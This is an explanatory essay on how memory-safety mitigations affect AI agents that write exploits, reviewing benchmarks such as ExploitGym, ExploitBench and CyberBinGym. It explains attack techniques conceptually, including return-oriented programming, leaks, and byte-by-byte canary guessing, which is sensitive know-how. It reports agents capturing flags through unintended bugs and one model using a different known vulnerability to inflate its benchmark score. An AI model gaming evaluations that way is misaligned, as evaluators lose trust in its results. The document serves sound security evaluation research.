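# Do memory-safety mitigations still slow exploitation by AI agents?

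## How a memory bug becomes an attack, and where mitigations intervene

Operating systems, web browsers and much of the software that handles files and network traffic are written in C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer. Mistakes in managing memory are common, and some let an attacker who controls only the program's input take over the program. Memory-safety mitigations are protections that compilers, operating systems, processors and browsers add around such code. They make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. Exploiting a bug means turning it into a breach, usually by running unauthorised code.

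Mitigations protect code whose bugs haven't been fixed. Fixing every bug would be better, as Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2014) acknowledge in *Eternal War in Memory*, a survey of the field, but bugs are hard to find, and nobody is going to rewrite billions of lines of existing C and C++. When a mitigation detects an attack, it shuts the program down, whereas a proper fix lets the program recover and keep running.

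Engineers designed these protections against human attackers, whose time is scarce. AI agents can now do some of those attackers' work. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes giving AI agents a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter far smaller than the ones in Chrome and Firefox. Heelan switched on various modern mitigations, and the agents produced more than 40 distinct working exploits. How much each mitigation still slows an AI agent depends a good deal on which step of the attack it blocks.

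### Three kinds of memory bug

A running program keeps its instructions, its variables and the data it receives in one long row of numbered bytes. A pointer is a variable that holds one of those numbers, called an address, which the program uses to find what is stored there. Portland State University's *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explains to students that, in the basic design of the machine, no hardware tag separates instruction bytes from bytes that came from a user.

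In a buffer overflow, the program writes or reads past the end of the space it reserved, because a length check is missing or wrong. In a use-after-free, the program releases an object but keeps a pointer to it. The memory manager then reuses the space, and the program treats the new contents as the old object. If an attacker supplied those contents, the attacker controls what the program reads there, including any code addresses. In a type confusion, the program handles an object of one type as though it had another, so it may use a plain number from the attacker as a pointer. *SoK*, a systematic review by Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert of how defences against these bugs fail, describes type confusion as a popular source of zero-day vulnerabilities, meaning those unknown to the software's maintainers.

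The C and C++ standards leave the outcome of these errors undefined, so the program may crash or continue with corrupted memory, and an attacker wants it to continue.

### From crash to code execution

A hypothetical photo server, written in C, lets visitors attach a caption to a picture. It reserves 64 bytes for the caption, followed by a number that records the caption's length. Both are on the stack, the region of memory where a program keeps the working data of the function it is running. The function's return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the function ends, is a little further along the stack. The programmer forgot to check that the caption fits in the 64 bytes.

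A visitor sends a caption of a thousand characters. The text overwrites the length field, the return address and the memory after it. When the function ends, the processor tries to continue at an address made of caption text. Nothing usable is there, so the operating system kills the server, and the attacker has achieved only a crash.

The stack canary, the earliest defence against this sort of overflow, applies at this point. It is a secret value that the compiler places before the return address and the program checks before the function returns. The thousand-character caption cannot reach the return address without overwriting the canary, so the check fails and the server stops. According to Szekeres and colleagues, the check typically slows the program by less than 1 percent. However, it detects only contiguous writes that overwrite the canary, and it doesn't protect data that lies in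 front of the canary, such as the length field.

So the visitor sends a shorter caption, just long enough to change the length field, which leaves the canary intact. The server sends the caption back as a confirmation, using the length field to set how much it sends, so it also sends several hundred bytes of neighbouring memory. Exploit writers call a reusable ability like this a primitive. This one reads a stretch of memory next to the caption, while stronger primitives read or write at any address the attacker chooses. Much of the skill in exploitation lies in turning a weak primitive into a strong one. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests AI agents on bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, divides exploitation into a ladder of 16 capabilities. The lowest are reaching the faulty code and triggering the bug. Above them come primitives that work only inside the engine, then primitives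 that reach the whole process, and finally control of execution. A model that can only crash a program therefore lacks most of the capabilities on the ladder.

The bytes that the server sent back include the canary's value and the return address. This is an information leak, a disclosure of memory contents or addresses that the attacker was not meant to learn. Leaks help attackers get past address space layout randomisation (ASLR), in which the operating system places a program's memory regions at random positions. Position-independent executables (PIE) extend this to the program's own code, and KASLR does the same for the operating system's kernel. An attacker who does not know where any code is cannot choose where to redirect execution. But ordinary ASLR moves a program or a library as one block, so one leaked code address reveals where the rest of that block is. Szekeres and colleagues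 call leaks the fundamental line of attack against every defence that relies on randomness. The same leak defeats the canary, because the canary only works while its value is secret.

Now the visitor sends another long caption, with the correct canary value in place and a new return address after it. When the function ends, the canary check passes and the processor jumps to the attacker's address. This is called a control-flow hijack. Two later mitigations apply at this stage. Control-flow integrity (CFI) adds run-time checks that restrict indirect jumps and calls, whose destinations the program reads from memory, to permitted targets. A shadow stack is a protected second copy of the return addresses, which the processor compares with the ordinary stack on each return. In the photo server, a shadow stack would catch the forged address even though the canary check passed.

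Without those checks, the attacker still needs code to jump to. Attackers used to put machine instructions in the input itself, in this case the caption, and jump to them. Non-executable memory, also called W⊕X or data execution prevention, stopped this. It allows a page of memory to be writable or executable but never both, so the processor will not run anything from the page that holds the caption. The hardware enforces this rule, so the overhead is negligible. Browsers are an exception because they translate JavaScript into machine code while a website is running, so they have to write code and then run it. The JavaScript comes from the website, so an attacker who controls the site can influence the machine code.

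Attackers responded by reusing code already in memory. In the simplest version, they send the processor to an existing library function, such as one that runs a system command. Return-oriented programming (ROP) generalises this by chaining gadgets, which are short runs of instructions in the program's own code that each end in a return instruction. Instead of injecting instructions, attackers use the overflow to fill the stack with the addresses of the gadgets they want to run. Each return instruction takes its destination from the stack, so the processor runs one gadget after another until together they have done what the injected code would have done.

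Most of the later defences can be understood as ways to make that list harder to build or use. ASLR hides the addresses that belong on it, a shadow stack rejects forged returns, and CFI limits where an indirect jump can go. Attackers adapted to each defence. Jacobs and colleagues recount that once CFI schemes limited jumps to the beginnings of functions, attackers began to chain whole functions instead of fragments. The defences also depend on one another. Every CFI scheme assumes that non-executable memory is already in place, because an attacker who can rewrite or add code can bypass the checks inside it.

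If all of these mitigations fail and the attacker's code runs, a process sandbox, a set of operating-system limits on what a compromised process may do, can still keep that code away from files and other programs. Szekeres and colleagues leave sandboxes out of their attack model because a sandbox limits the damage from a compromise but does not prevent it. Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, also has a heap sandbox, which acts much earlier in an attack. It confines corrupted objects to one region of memory, so a primitive gained inside the engine does not immediately give access to the rest of the process.

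Real attacks are more complicated than the photo server example. Jacobs and colleagues point out that exploit writers often repeat the loop several times, using one bug to learn an address and another to gain a better primitive. Some attacks never hijack control flow at all. If an overflow can change a variable that records whether the visitor is an administrator, the attacker can gain administrator access while every jump and return stays legitimate, so neither CFI nor a shadow stack detects the attack.

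### Friction and hard barriers

Some mitigations create friction, which adds work or guessing to an attack, while others are hard barriers that remove a step the attack needs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's account of an AI model with unusually strong hacking skills. They suggest that protections that rely mainly on friction may weaken considerably against attackers who have such models.

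ASLR on an older 32-bit system adds friction. The small address space leaves few positions to choose from, so an attacker whose target restarts after every crash can keep guessing. Non-executable memory is a hard barrier to injected code, because the processor will not run instructions from a page that the system has marked as data, however many times the attacker tries.

Yet many mitigations are partly friction and partly barrier, including the same two examples. Non-executable memory stops attackers from running code they have injected, but they can still reuse existing code if they do the work of finding gadgets and fitting them together. ASLR with plenty of randomness nearly always stops an attacker who gets one guess, unless a memory address leaks. Carlini and colleagues list KASLR as a hard barrier alongside non-executable memory, but they also describe their model defeating it on Linux,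 using one bug to read kernel memory and a second to write to it. With only the second bug, the attacker would not know what the write would hit, so KASLR raised the number of bugs needed from one to two. Whether that makes KASLR friction or a barrier depends on how easily the attacker can find the extra bug, which depends on the attacker and the software as much as on the mitigation.

### What an exploitation agent is

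An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a shell and a debugger, without step-by-step human direction. The model reads the task and issues a command. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next command. The loop ends when the model finishes or the budget runs out. The setup can be very simple. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability, and let it read code, run the program and add debugging output as it saw fit.

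Researchers testing exploitation specifically usually give the agent a known bug to start from. In most of these tests the bug is an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a patch. N-days are dangerous outside the laboratory too, because many machines go unpatched for a while and attackers can use the patch to find the mistake. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) supplies the source code and build scripts, an input that triggers the bug, a written description, the compiled program, and a remote copy of the target that the agent can attack and reset without limit. It withholds the patch by default. Lee and Brumley instead give their agents the patch but no triggering input, along with debuggers and several builds of the vulnerable engine.

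That is a lot of help, but an attacker who targets open-source software could realistically have as much. The help also means that success in such a test shows the ability to exploit a given bug, not to find one.

Exploitation suits this way of working because success is easy to check. Wang and colleagues place a new secret, called a flag, where the agent has no legitimate way to read it, so an agent that submits the right value has almost certainly run code it had no permission to run. For some of his tasks, Heelan checked for a network connection instead. The QuickJS interpreter cannot normally open one or start another program, so only a successful exploit could cause the connection. He argues that solving a task depends on how much computation is available if the agent can search for solutions without human help and a fast, accurate, automatic check can recognise a solution. Exploit writing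 meets both conditions, but moving around inside a victim's network fits less well, because a single wrong step there may alert the defenders and end the operation, whereas a crash on a private test copy does no harm.

An agent can rehearse on a copy of the target, learning the layout of the code and working out a complete attack in advance, but with ASLR on, the real target will have different addresses. A reliable exploit must therefore obtain those addresses while it runs or avoid needing them. Non-executable memory and CFI behave the same way on the copy as on the target, so the agent can find out beforehand exactly what they permit. In Heelan's experiment, the agents used known flaws and gaps in how systems deploy the mitigations, as human exploit developers usually do. The combinations were new, but the agents did not break any mitigation in a new and general way.

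Automatic exploit generation predates language models, but the systems of the 2010s followed fixed recipes. Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues built the first system to go from program to exploit without a person, and *AEG* (2011) reports that it produced 16 control-flow hijacks across 14 open-source projects. It needed source code and, as *The Coming Era of AlphaHacking* (2018) notes, particular compilers and running conditions. Its successor, Mayhem, handled only overwritten instruction pointers and misused format strings, according to *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017). Many of these generators also assumed that some defences were off, although one called Q was designed to get exploits past non-executable memory and ASLR. The systems could exploit almost no bugs in the heap, where programs keep longer-lived objects. *Automatic Techniques to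 Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives* (2019) reports, citing the organisers, that only one heap vulnerability was exploited in the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between fully automatic hacking systems. An AI agent isn't limited to a fixed recipe, so when a canary or a sandbox stops one approach, it can go back to the source code and try another.

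## How researchers measure what mitigations cost an agent

The simplest way to measure how much a mitigation hinders an agent is to give the agent the same bug twice, once with the mitigation off and once with it on. ExploitGym, which Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, is the main experiment of this kind. Academic researchers designed it, and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored the paper, provided access to their models and helped run some of the tests.

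### The ExploitGym experiment

The benchmark has 898 tasks, each based on a real N-day. Of these, 520 are in ordinary userspace programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 are in V8, and 193 are in the Linux kernel. Most of the userspace bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds generated inputs to open-source projects and records which inputs break them. For V8, the researchers used only bugs reported since Chrome turned on the heap sandbox by default, so that switching the sandbox on would be a realistic test.

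ExploitGym has two switches for each kind of software. In userspace, one controls ASLR and PIE together, and the other controls stack canaries. V8 has switches for ASLR and the heap sandbox. The kernel has one for KASLR and one for user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary process extra powers inside an isolated area and so lets it reach more of the kernel's code. The researchers flip a switch by recompiling the program or changing a system setting, without changing the bug. ExploitGym has no switch for CFI, shadow stacks or non-executable memory, so it can't measure how much those hinder an agent.

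Seven models attempted every task with the mitigations off. Each had one attempt of up to two hours per task and used a standard coding agent with no specialised exploitation tools. The AI companies disabled their safety filters for the tests, but the models could still refuse, and GPT-5.4 refused 36 times. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a bug was not exploitable. Some failures therefore reflect refusals or early stopping more than a lack of skill.

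Agents often captured the secret flag by exploiting an easier bug nearby instead of the intended one. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the full record of each successful attempt to a second AI agent, which judged whether the exploit relied on the intended vulnerability. They did not count attempts that used a different bug.

To check the judges, two researchers labelled 59 of these attempts by hand and set one aside because neither could decide. On the other 58, a judge built on GPT-5.5 matched the human label every time. A judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched it 56 times, and both times it was wrong, it gave credit for an exploit that had used an unrelated bug. In most of the experiment, both judges scored every attempt and people settled the disagreements, which occurred in 19 of 313 cases.

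Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge checked their exploits. In the hand-labelled sample, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug. At the same error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's successes would have been wrongly accepted, too few to change the overall result.

### Results with mitigations on

With mitigations off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 bugs, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. Wang and colleagues then turned mitigations on and re-ran each model on the tasks it had solved. The survival rate is the share of those tasks that the model solved again.

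| Model | Solved, mitigations off | Solved again, mitigations on | Survival rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% | 22–36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 18% | 12–25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 6% | 2–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 0–20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0–24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0–35% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0–49% |

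The last column gives the Wilson interval, a standard way to show how far off a percentage could be because the sample is small. It assumes the tasks are independent and does not account for other sources of error.

Across all seven models, 69 of 369 successful exploits (19 percent) still worked despite the mitigations. Two models may have exploited the same bug, so these 69 exploits may cover fewer than 69 bugs. The best model got past the mitigations on 45 bugs.

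The mitigations also widened the gap between models. Mythos Preview solved about three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with mitigations off and 15 times as many with them on, although the second ratio is imprecise because GPT-5.4 solved only three tasks with them on. The zeros at the bottom of the table are weaker evidence than they look. GLM-5.1 solved only four tasks with mitigations off, and if each success had the same chance of surviving mitigations as one of GPT-5.5's, all four would be lost nearly half the time.

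Each model's survival rate is also based on a different set of bugs. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved another 26 that no other model did. A stronger model's successes are likely to include harder bugs, and if those are also harder to exploit with mitigations on, they lower its survival rate. Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions that the other models didn't get.

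### How far to trust the survival rates

The biggest problem is that the researchers re-ran only the tasks the agent had solved. An agent doesn't make the same choices every time, so it may solve a task once and fail the next time. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks. On the first run it solves about 50. If the researchers re-run those 50 without turning on a mitigation, it solves about 25, so the survival rate is about 50 percent. The agent would also solve about 25 of the tasks it failed the first time if those were re-run too.

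More generally, let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent solves task $i$ with mitigations off, and $q_i$ the probability that it solves the task with them on. The survival rate should then come out at about

$$S \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

If the mitigations have no effect, $q_i$ equals $p_i$ and the formula becomes $\sum p_i^2 / \sum p_i$. This is below 100 percent unless an agent that succeeds at a task once is certain to succeed again.

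Researchers can correct for this by re-running the successful tasks with mitigations still off and using the number that succeed again as the baseline. Wang and colleagues report no such run in the main text or appendices. If Mythos Preview could repeat 80 percent of its 157 successes, the baseline would be about 126 tasks. It still succeeded on 45 tasks with mitigations on, so its survival rate would rise from 29 to 36 percent. If it could repeat only 60 percent, the rate would be 48 percent. The published rates therefore probably exaggerate the effect of the mitigations, by an unknown amount.

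Luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though. The four weakest models had 38 successes between them and repeated none. Even if they could normally repeat only one success in five, the chance of 38 failures in a row would be about 1 in 5,000. The researchers also examined in detail one V8 exploit by GPT-5.4 that failed once the defences were back on, and identified the steps that the defences blocked.

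A second limitation is that the results don't separate the effects of individual mitigations. Each mitigation can be switched on separately, but Wang and colleagues report only one condition with mitigations on. When a userspace exploit failed, readers can't tell from the published numbers whether ASLR or the canary was responsible.

It isn't entirely clear which settings the researchers used. For the re-run, they refer readers to the list of switches without saying how each one was set. This matters most in the kernel, where closing off user namespaces can put some bugs out of the agent's reach altogether, rather than just making them harder to exploit. The account of the GPT-5.4 exploit adds to the uncertainty because it mentions turning on Chrome's renderer sandbox, a process sandbox around the part of the browser that handles web pages. That sandbox is not on the list of switches, and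 the target was V8's stand-alone shell, not the full browser.

The time limit also makes it hard to tell whether a mitigation slows an agent down or stops it entirely. Mythos Preview's successful runs took 55 minutes on average with mitigations off. If the re-runs had the same two-hour limit, which the paper doesn't specify, a mitigation that tripled the time needed would have pushed many of them past it. In the table, those runs would look the same as runs where exploitation was impossible.

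Time and money would be more direct measures of an agent's effort, but Wang and colleagues report them only for the runs with mitigations off, where GPT-5.5's successes took 50 minutes and cost about $23 on average. Without the same figures for the exploits that still worked with mitigations on, we can't tell how much extra work the mitigations caused.

The unlimited resets make randomisation easier for the agents to attack than it would be on a real system that stays down after a crash or alerts its owner.

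Finally, some of the tasks may be impossible. Many of the bugs come from automated testing tools, which look for crashes whether or not an attacker could exploit them, and Wang and colleagues don't have a known working exploit for every task. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, 17 percent of the total, but nobody knows the highest possible score.

The survival rate avoids part of this problem because it includes only bugs that the agent has already exploited with mitigations off. But some of those bugs may be impossible for anyone to exploit with mitigations on. For example, a bug that corrupts memory without revealing an address could be unexploitable under ASLR if the program has no other leak. Testing human experts on the same tasks with the same settings could help show how many such bugs there are, but the experiment had no human comparison group.

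### ExploitBench keeps the mitigations on

ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's test of agents on V8, has no condition with mitigations off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark's targets as 41 bugs in V8's default release builds, with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries all enabled. ExploitBench limits the agent to 300 turns, in each of which it issues a command and reads the result, whereas the original ExploitGym had a two-hour limit.

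It also gives partial credit. Software checks which of the 16 capabilities on the ladder the agent has demonstrated, so the agent can't earn credit just by claiming to have read a piece of memory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, describes the scoring rules. A model gets five attempts at each bug, and its score is the number of different capabilities it showed across all five, divided by 16. If any attempt reaches arbitrary code execution, the model gets full marks for that bug. The final score is the average over the 41 bugs.

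A model that shows four capabilities in one attempt and four different ones in another therefore scores 50 percent on that bug. An overall score of 50 percent could mean that the model fully exploited half the bugs and showed no capabilities on the rest, or that it showed half the capabilities on every bug. Combining attempts also raises the scores of unreliable models. A model that reaches code execution in a fifth of its attempts has a 67 percent chance of a full score after five attempts, but would have a 20 percent chance of success on ExploitGym, which allows one attempt.

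The ladder shows where an agent gets stuck. If an agent gains primitives inside V8 on many bugs but never one that reaches the rest of the process, the heap sandbox is a likely reason. ExploitGym would record those attempts as failures, just like attempts in which the agent never understood the bug.

But ExploitBench's results can't confirm that the sandbox stopped the agent, because the agent never tries the same bugs without it. The agent might have got stuck there anyway, because it lacked skill or the bug was too weak. To find out how many more bugs it could exploit without the sandbox, researchers need an on/off comparison like ExploitGym's. They could also run ExploitBench's ladder with individual mitigations on and off, which would show where agents stop and which mitigation stops them.

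The two benchmarks also treat unintended bugs differently. OpenAI found that in one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, recalled a different V8 vulnerability that was already public, and used it to run code. OpenAI cites this as an example of why Astra's perfect score on the benchmark may be inflated. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such successes.

A limit on turns can distort results as much as a limit on time. OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench from 20 V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent on this version under the 300-turn limit and 11.5 percent at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. The first score therefore reflected only roughly half of what the model could do.

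### The revised ExploitGym and later scores

For its September 2026 results, OpenAI used a revised ExploitGym with 869 tasks: 502 in userspace, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel. Agents now work offline, whereas in the original they could install software packages from approved sites. OpenAI says working offline makes it harder for agents to cheat or break out of the test environment. It ran its own models with a cap on the amount of text they could produce but without the usual six-hour time limit. OpenAI says its models are fast enough that removing the limit makes little difference.

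GPT-6 Astra exploited the intended bug in 42.4 percent of these tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30.3 percent. OpenAI also lists three Anthropic models: Claude Fable 5.1 (30.4 percent), Claude Fable 5 (28.4 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (22.0 percent). The two Fable scores come from Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Each figure is the model's best result across reasoning-effort settings, which control how much it thinks before acting.

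OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement or the system card's description of the test whether the mitigations were on. They were probably off, since the main scores in the original experiment came from runs without them. If so, the closest earlier figure is Mythos Preview's 17 percent, and the best score has more than doubled since May, although the tasks and limits have changed. If the mitigations were on, the comparison would be with Mythos Preview's 45 exploits that still worked with them on, about 5 percent of the original tasks, and the increase would be more than eightfold.

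OpenAI didn't publish matching runs with mitigations off and on, so its figures don't give a survival rate for Astra or Sol. A higher score with mitigations off doesn't imply a higher survival rate, because the additional bugs a better agent exploits may be harder to exploit with ASLR or a sandbox in place. Its survival rate could then stay the same or fall.

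## Address randomisation and stack canaries in ordinary programs

Most programs on a modern Linux machine have address randomisation (ASLR together with PIE) and stack canaries, the two mitigations that ExploitGym can switch off in its userspace tasks. Both depend on a secret, and an attacker can guess it, leak it, or find an attack that doesn't need it. AI agents are no better than people at guessing random numbers, so they gain mostly by finding leaks and avoiding the secret.

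### What Linux randomises

When a program starts, Linux places its stack, heap and shared libraries at random addresses. Unless the program is built as a position-independent executable (PIE), its own code is at the same address every time, so an attacker can reuse pieces of it without knowing where the libraries are.

Linux chooses these positions anew each time the program starts, and they last until it exits. But many servers handle visitors by forking, or making copies of themselves, and each copy has the same memory layout as the original.

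Linux randomises only some bits of an address. It allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes ($2^{12}$) and moves a program or library by whole pages, so the lowest 12 bits of a function's address are the same on every run. The highest bits don't vary either, because a program can use only part of the 64-bit range. On ordinary x86-64 PCs and servers, the kernel by default randomises 28 bits for the shared libraries and another 28 for a position-independent program, which gives each about 268 million possible positions. An administrator can raise both to 32 bits.

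### How long guessing takes

Suppose $b$ bits of an address are unknown, so there are $N = 2^b$ equally likely positions, and every wrong guess crashes the program. If the program restarts with new addresses after each crash, earlier failures tell the attacker nothing, and each guess succeeds with probability $1/N$. The expected number of guesses, $E$, is one guess plus, if that guess fails, the same expected number again:

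$$E = 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)E, \quad \text{so} \quad E = N = 2^b$$

If the addresses stay the same, the attacker can cross off each wrong position. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the average number of guesses is

$$\frac{N+1}{2} \approx 2^{b-1}$$

Changing the addresses after every crash therefore only doubles the work, which is the same as adding one random bit. The table shows the average time for an attacker who can make 100 guesses a second.

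| Unknown bits | Possible positions | Addresses change after each crash | Addresses stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 268,435,456 | 31 days | 16 days |
| 16 | 65,536 | 11 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 4 | 16 | 0.16 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

If the server took a second to restart after each crash, the search would take eight and a half years instead of 31 days, and somebody would probably notice the crashes. An attacker making 100 guesses a second would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a 28-bit address in the two hours that ExploitGym allowed for its main runs. A short script does the guessing, so it takes an agent as long as it takes a person.

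Guessing addresses worked on 32-bit systems. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) describes an attack on the Apache web server, running on a version of Linux that randomised only 16 bits of library addresses. Apache forked its workers, so each replacement for a crashed worker had the same addresses. The attack took 216 seconds on average.

### Leaks and partial pointers

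One information leak can reduce the 28 unknown bits to zero, because distances inside a library don't change when Linux moves it. If one function is 150,000 bytes after another in the attacker's own copy, an attacker who learns the earlier function's address on the target can add 150,000 to get the later one's. The attacker can find everything else in the library the same way. Linux also tends to load libraries next to one another, so a single leaked address often reveals where several of them are. A leaked library address doesn't directly reveal the stack or the code of a position-independent program, which have their own random positions.

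The attacker must use a leaked address before the program restarts. That is often possible with a server that keeps a connection open, or with a browser, where the attacker's JavaScript can read an address and calculate with it straight away. It is harder with a program that reads one file and exits, because by the time the attacker sees the address, the program has exited, and the next run will use a different one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that ExploitBench's scoring software replays the more advanced exploits under several random heap layouts, so an exploit that contains a fixed address fails.

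Some bugs let the attacker change only part of a pointer. An x86-64 machine stores the lowest byte of a number first, so a short overflow into a pointer changes the low bytes and leaves the rest correct, including most of the random bits. Changing only the lowest byte requires no guessing, because its eight bits are among the 12 that randomisation never changes. Changing two bytes affects those 12 bits and four random ones, which the attacker must guess, so one attempt in 16 succeeds on average.

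Overwriting only the lowest bytes of a pointer limits where the attacker can redirect it. Overwriting one byte can move the pointer only within a 256-byte block, and overwriting two bytes only within a 64-kilobyte block, so the attack works only if there is something useful nearby. The attacker also needs a bug that lets them stop writing partway through a pointer.

### Stack canaries

All the protected functions in a running program use the same canary value, and each places its own copy in front of its return address when it starts. On 64-bit Linux the canary is eight bytes long, with seven random bytes (56 bits) and one that is always zero. Many C functions treat a zero byte as the end of the text, so an attacker exploiting a bug in text handling often can't read the canary or write a correct one.

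A program checks a stack canary only when the function returns, so an overflow that changes a code address used before then can give the attacker control before the check runs. Canaries also don't stop overflows and use-after-frees in the heap, where there are no return addresses to protect. Even on the stack, a write with a wrong array index may change one distant location and leave the canary intact.

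Compilers don't put canaries in every function, either. Wang and colleagues report using GCC's basic option, `-fstack-protector`, in ExploitGym. This option mainly covers functions with buffers of eight bytes or more. Many Linux distributions use a broader setting, so ExploitGym's canaries may protect fewer functions than those on a typical machine.

Forking makes canaries much weaker. Suppose the photo server forks a new worker for each visitor. Every worker has the same canary, so an attacker who controls exactly where the overflow ends can guess it one byte at a time. The worker crashes if the byte is wrong and keeps running if it is right. Each byte takes at most 256 tries, so seven unknown bytes take at most 1,792 tries and average about 900. Guessing all seven at once would take about 36 quadrillion tries on average.

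Bittau, Belay and colleagues used this weakness in *Hacking Blind* (2014). Their automated tool took over 64-bit Linux servers that had ASLR, canaries and non-executable memory enabled, in under 4,000 requests, or about 20 minutes. It worked without a copy of the target program, but it needed a stack overflow and a server that kept replacing crashed workers with identical ones. Starting each worker as a new program prevents the attack by giving it a fresh canary and fresh addresses.

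In *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, exploited a stack overflow in a networking program compiled without canaries. When the researchers added canaries, the overflow set off the check and the program stopped. The agent looked for a leak and for something useful to overwrite without damaging the canary, but found neither. It also reported that every new connection got a different canary, so correct guesses would not carry over. For that agent and that bug, the canary was in effect a hard barrier. On a forking server, where correct guesses can carry over between connections, it might have added only a few minutes of guessing.

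### ExploitGym's userspace results

Until recently, language models weren't good enough at exploitation for these mitigations to matter much. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o, to attack five teaching exercises whose variables and functions had been renamed. No model produced a working exploit. In an exercise on reusing library functions, half of the attempts had wrong or missing addresses, and the researchers suggest that the models couldn't use the addresses even when they had them. Address randomisation, which hides addresses, makes little difference against a model that can't use them.

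A year later, the models in ExploitGym could exploit many real bugs in ordinary programs, and mitigations made a large difference. The table shows the userspace results.

| Model | Solved, mitigations off | Solved again, mitigations on | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 25 | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 10 | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 2 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 0 | 0% |
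| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Across the seven models, 37 of 246 successes (15 percent) survived. According to Wang and colleagues, agents got past ASLR by overwriting only part of a pointer and by guessing a few low bits. These methods avoid having to guess most of the random bits, which makes sense because anyone is unlikely to guess 28 bits in two hours. The researchers don't report how often agents used each method, or how many of the 37 exploits involved a bug that a canary could have caught.

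The combined survival rate was lower in userspace than in V8 or the Linux kernel, although ASLR and canaries are old and well-known defences. Part of the reason may be how the programs take input. Many of the userspace targets come from automated testing, where a small test program passes a single input to the code under test. An image or font file usually cannot read a leaked address and adjust itself, whereas a V8 exploit is a JavaScript program and can do both.

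### A comparison without source code

CyberBinGym contains a smaller on/off comparison with a newer model. Its 100 tasks come from bugs in 53 open-source projects. The agent gets two compiled versions of a program, one vulnerable and one patched, without source code or a description of the bug. It has to work out from the differences what the patch fixed, then attack a running copy of the vulnerable version. GPT-5.6 triggered the intended bug in 88 tasks and got a working exploit in 20, though the exploit didn't have to use the intended bug.

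Wijayadi and colleagues then rebuilt the programs for those 20 tasks with canaries, PIE and non-executable stacks. They also added full RELRO, which makes the program's table of library addresses read-only, and Fortify, which adds length checks to common copying functions. GPT-5.6 exploited two of the 20.

Both surviving exploits corrupted writable memory outside the stack and reused existing code, so they never touched a return address and avoided the stack canaries. One got around address randomisation by working out the program's layout from addresses in its diagnostic messages, which a production system might not reveal. The other reused a pointer already in memory and connected repeatedly until its guess about the remaining randomisation was correct.

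The canaries probably account for only part of the drop. According to the original bug reports, only four of the 20 tasks involved out-of-bounds access, which includes stack overflows. Most of the others involved use-after-frees or invalid pointers, which canaries aren't designed to catch. The reports are only a rough guide, though, because agents sometimes exploited a different bug.

The hardened runs cost $34.50 and took 2.5 hours on average, compared with $41.69 and 3.05 hours for the original successful runs. These averages don't show how much extra work the two successful hardened runs took, because the other 18 of the 20 failed and may have ended sooner.

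Unlike ExploitGym, CyberBinGym also tested how often an agent can repeat its own success when nothing changes. It ran GPT-5.6 three times on each of 20 tasks without hardening. The agent succeeded in 7 of the 60 runs (11.7 percent). It solved 25 percent of the tasks at least once in three runs, and an average of 20 percent at least once in two runs. These figures imply that it solved three tasks once, two tasks twice and none all three times. When one run solved a task, another run on the same task therefore succeeded about 29 percent of the time.

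At that rate, GPT-5.6 would have repeated only about six of its 20 exploits even without hardening, so the fairer comparison is between six and two, not 20 and two. Hardening probably did reduce the number, but the estimate of six comes from only seven successes, on tasks that may have differed in difficulty. Wijayadi and colleagues warn that the drop also partly reflects variation between runs and some failures to deliver exploits to the target.

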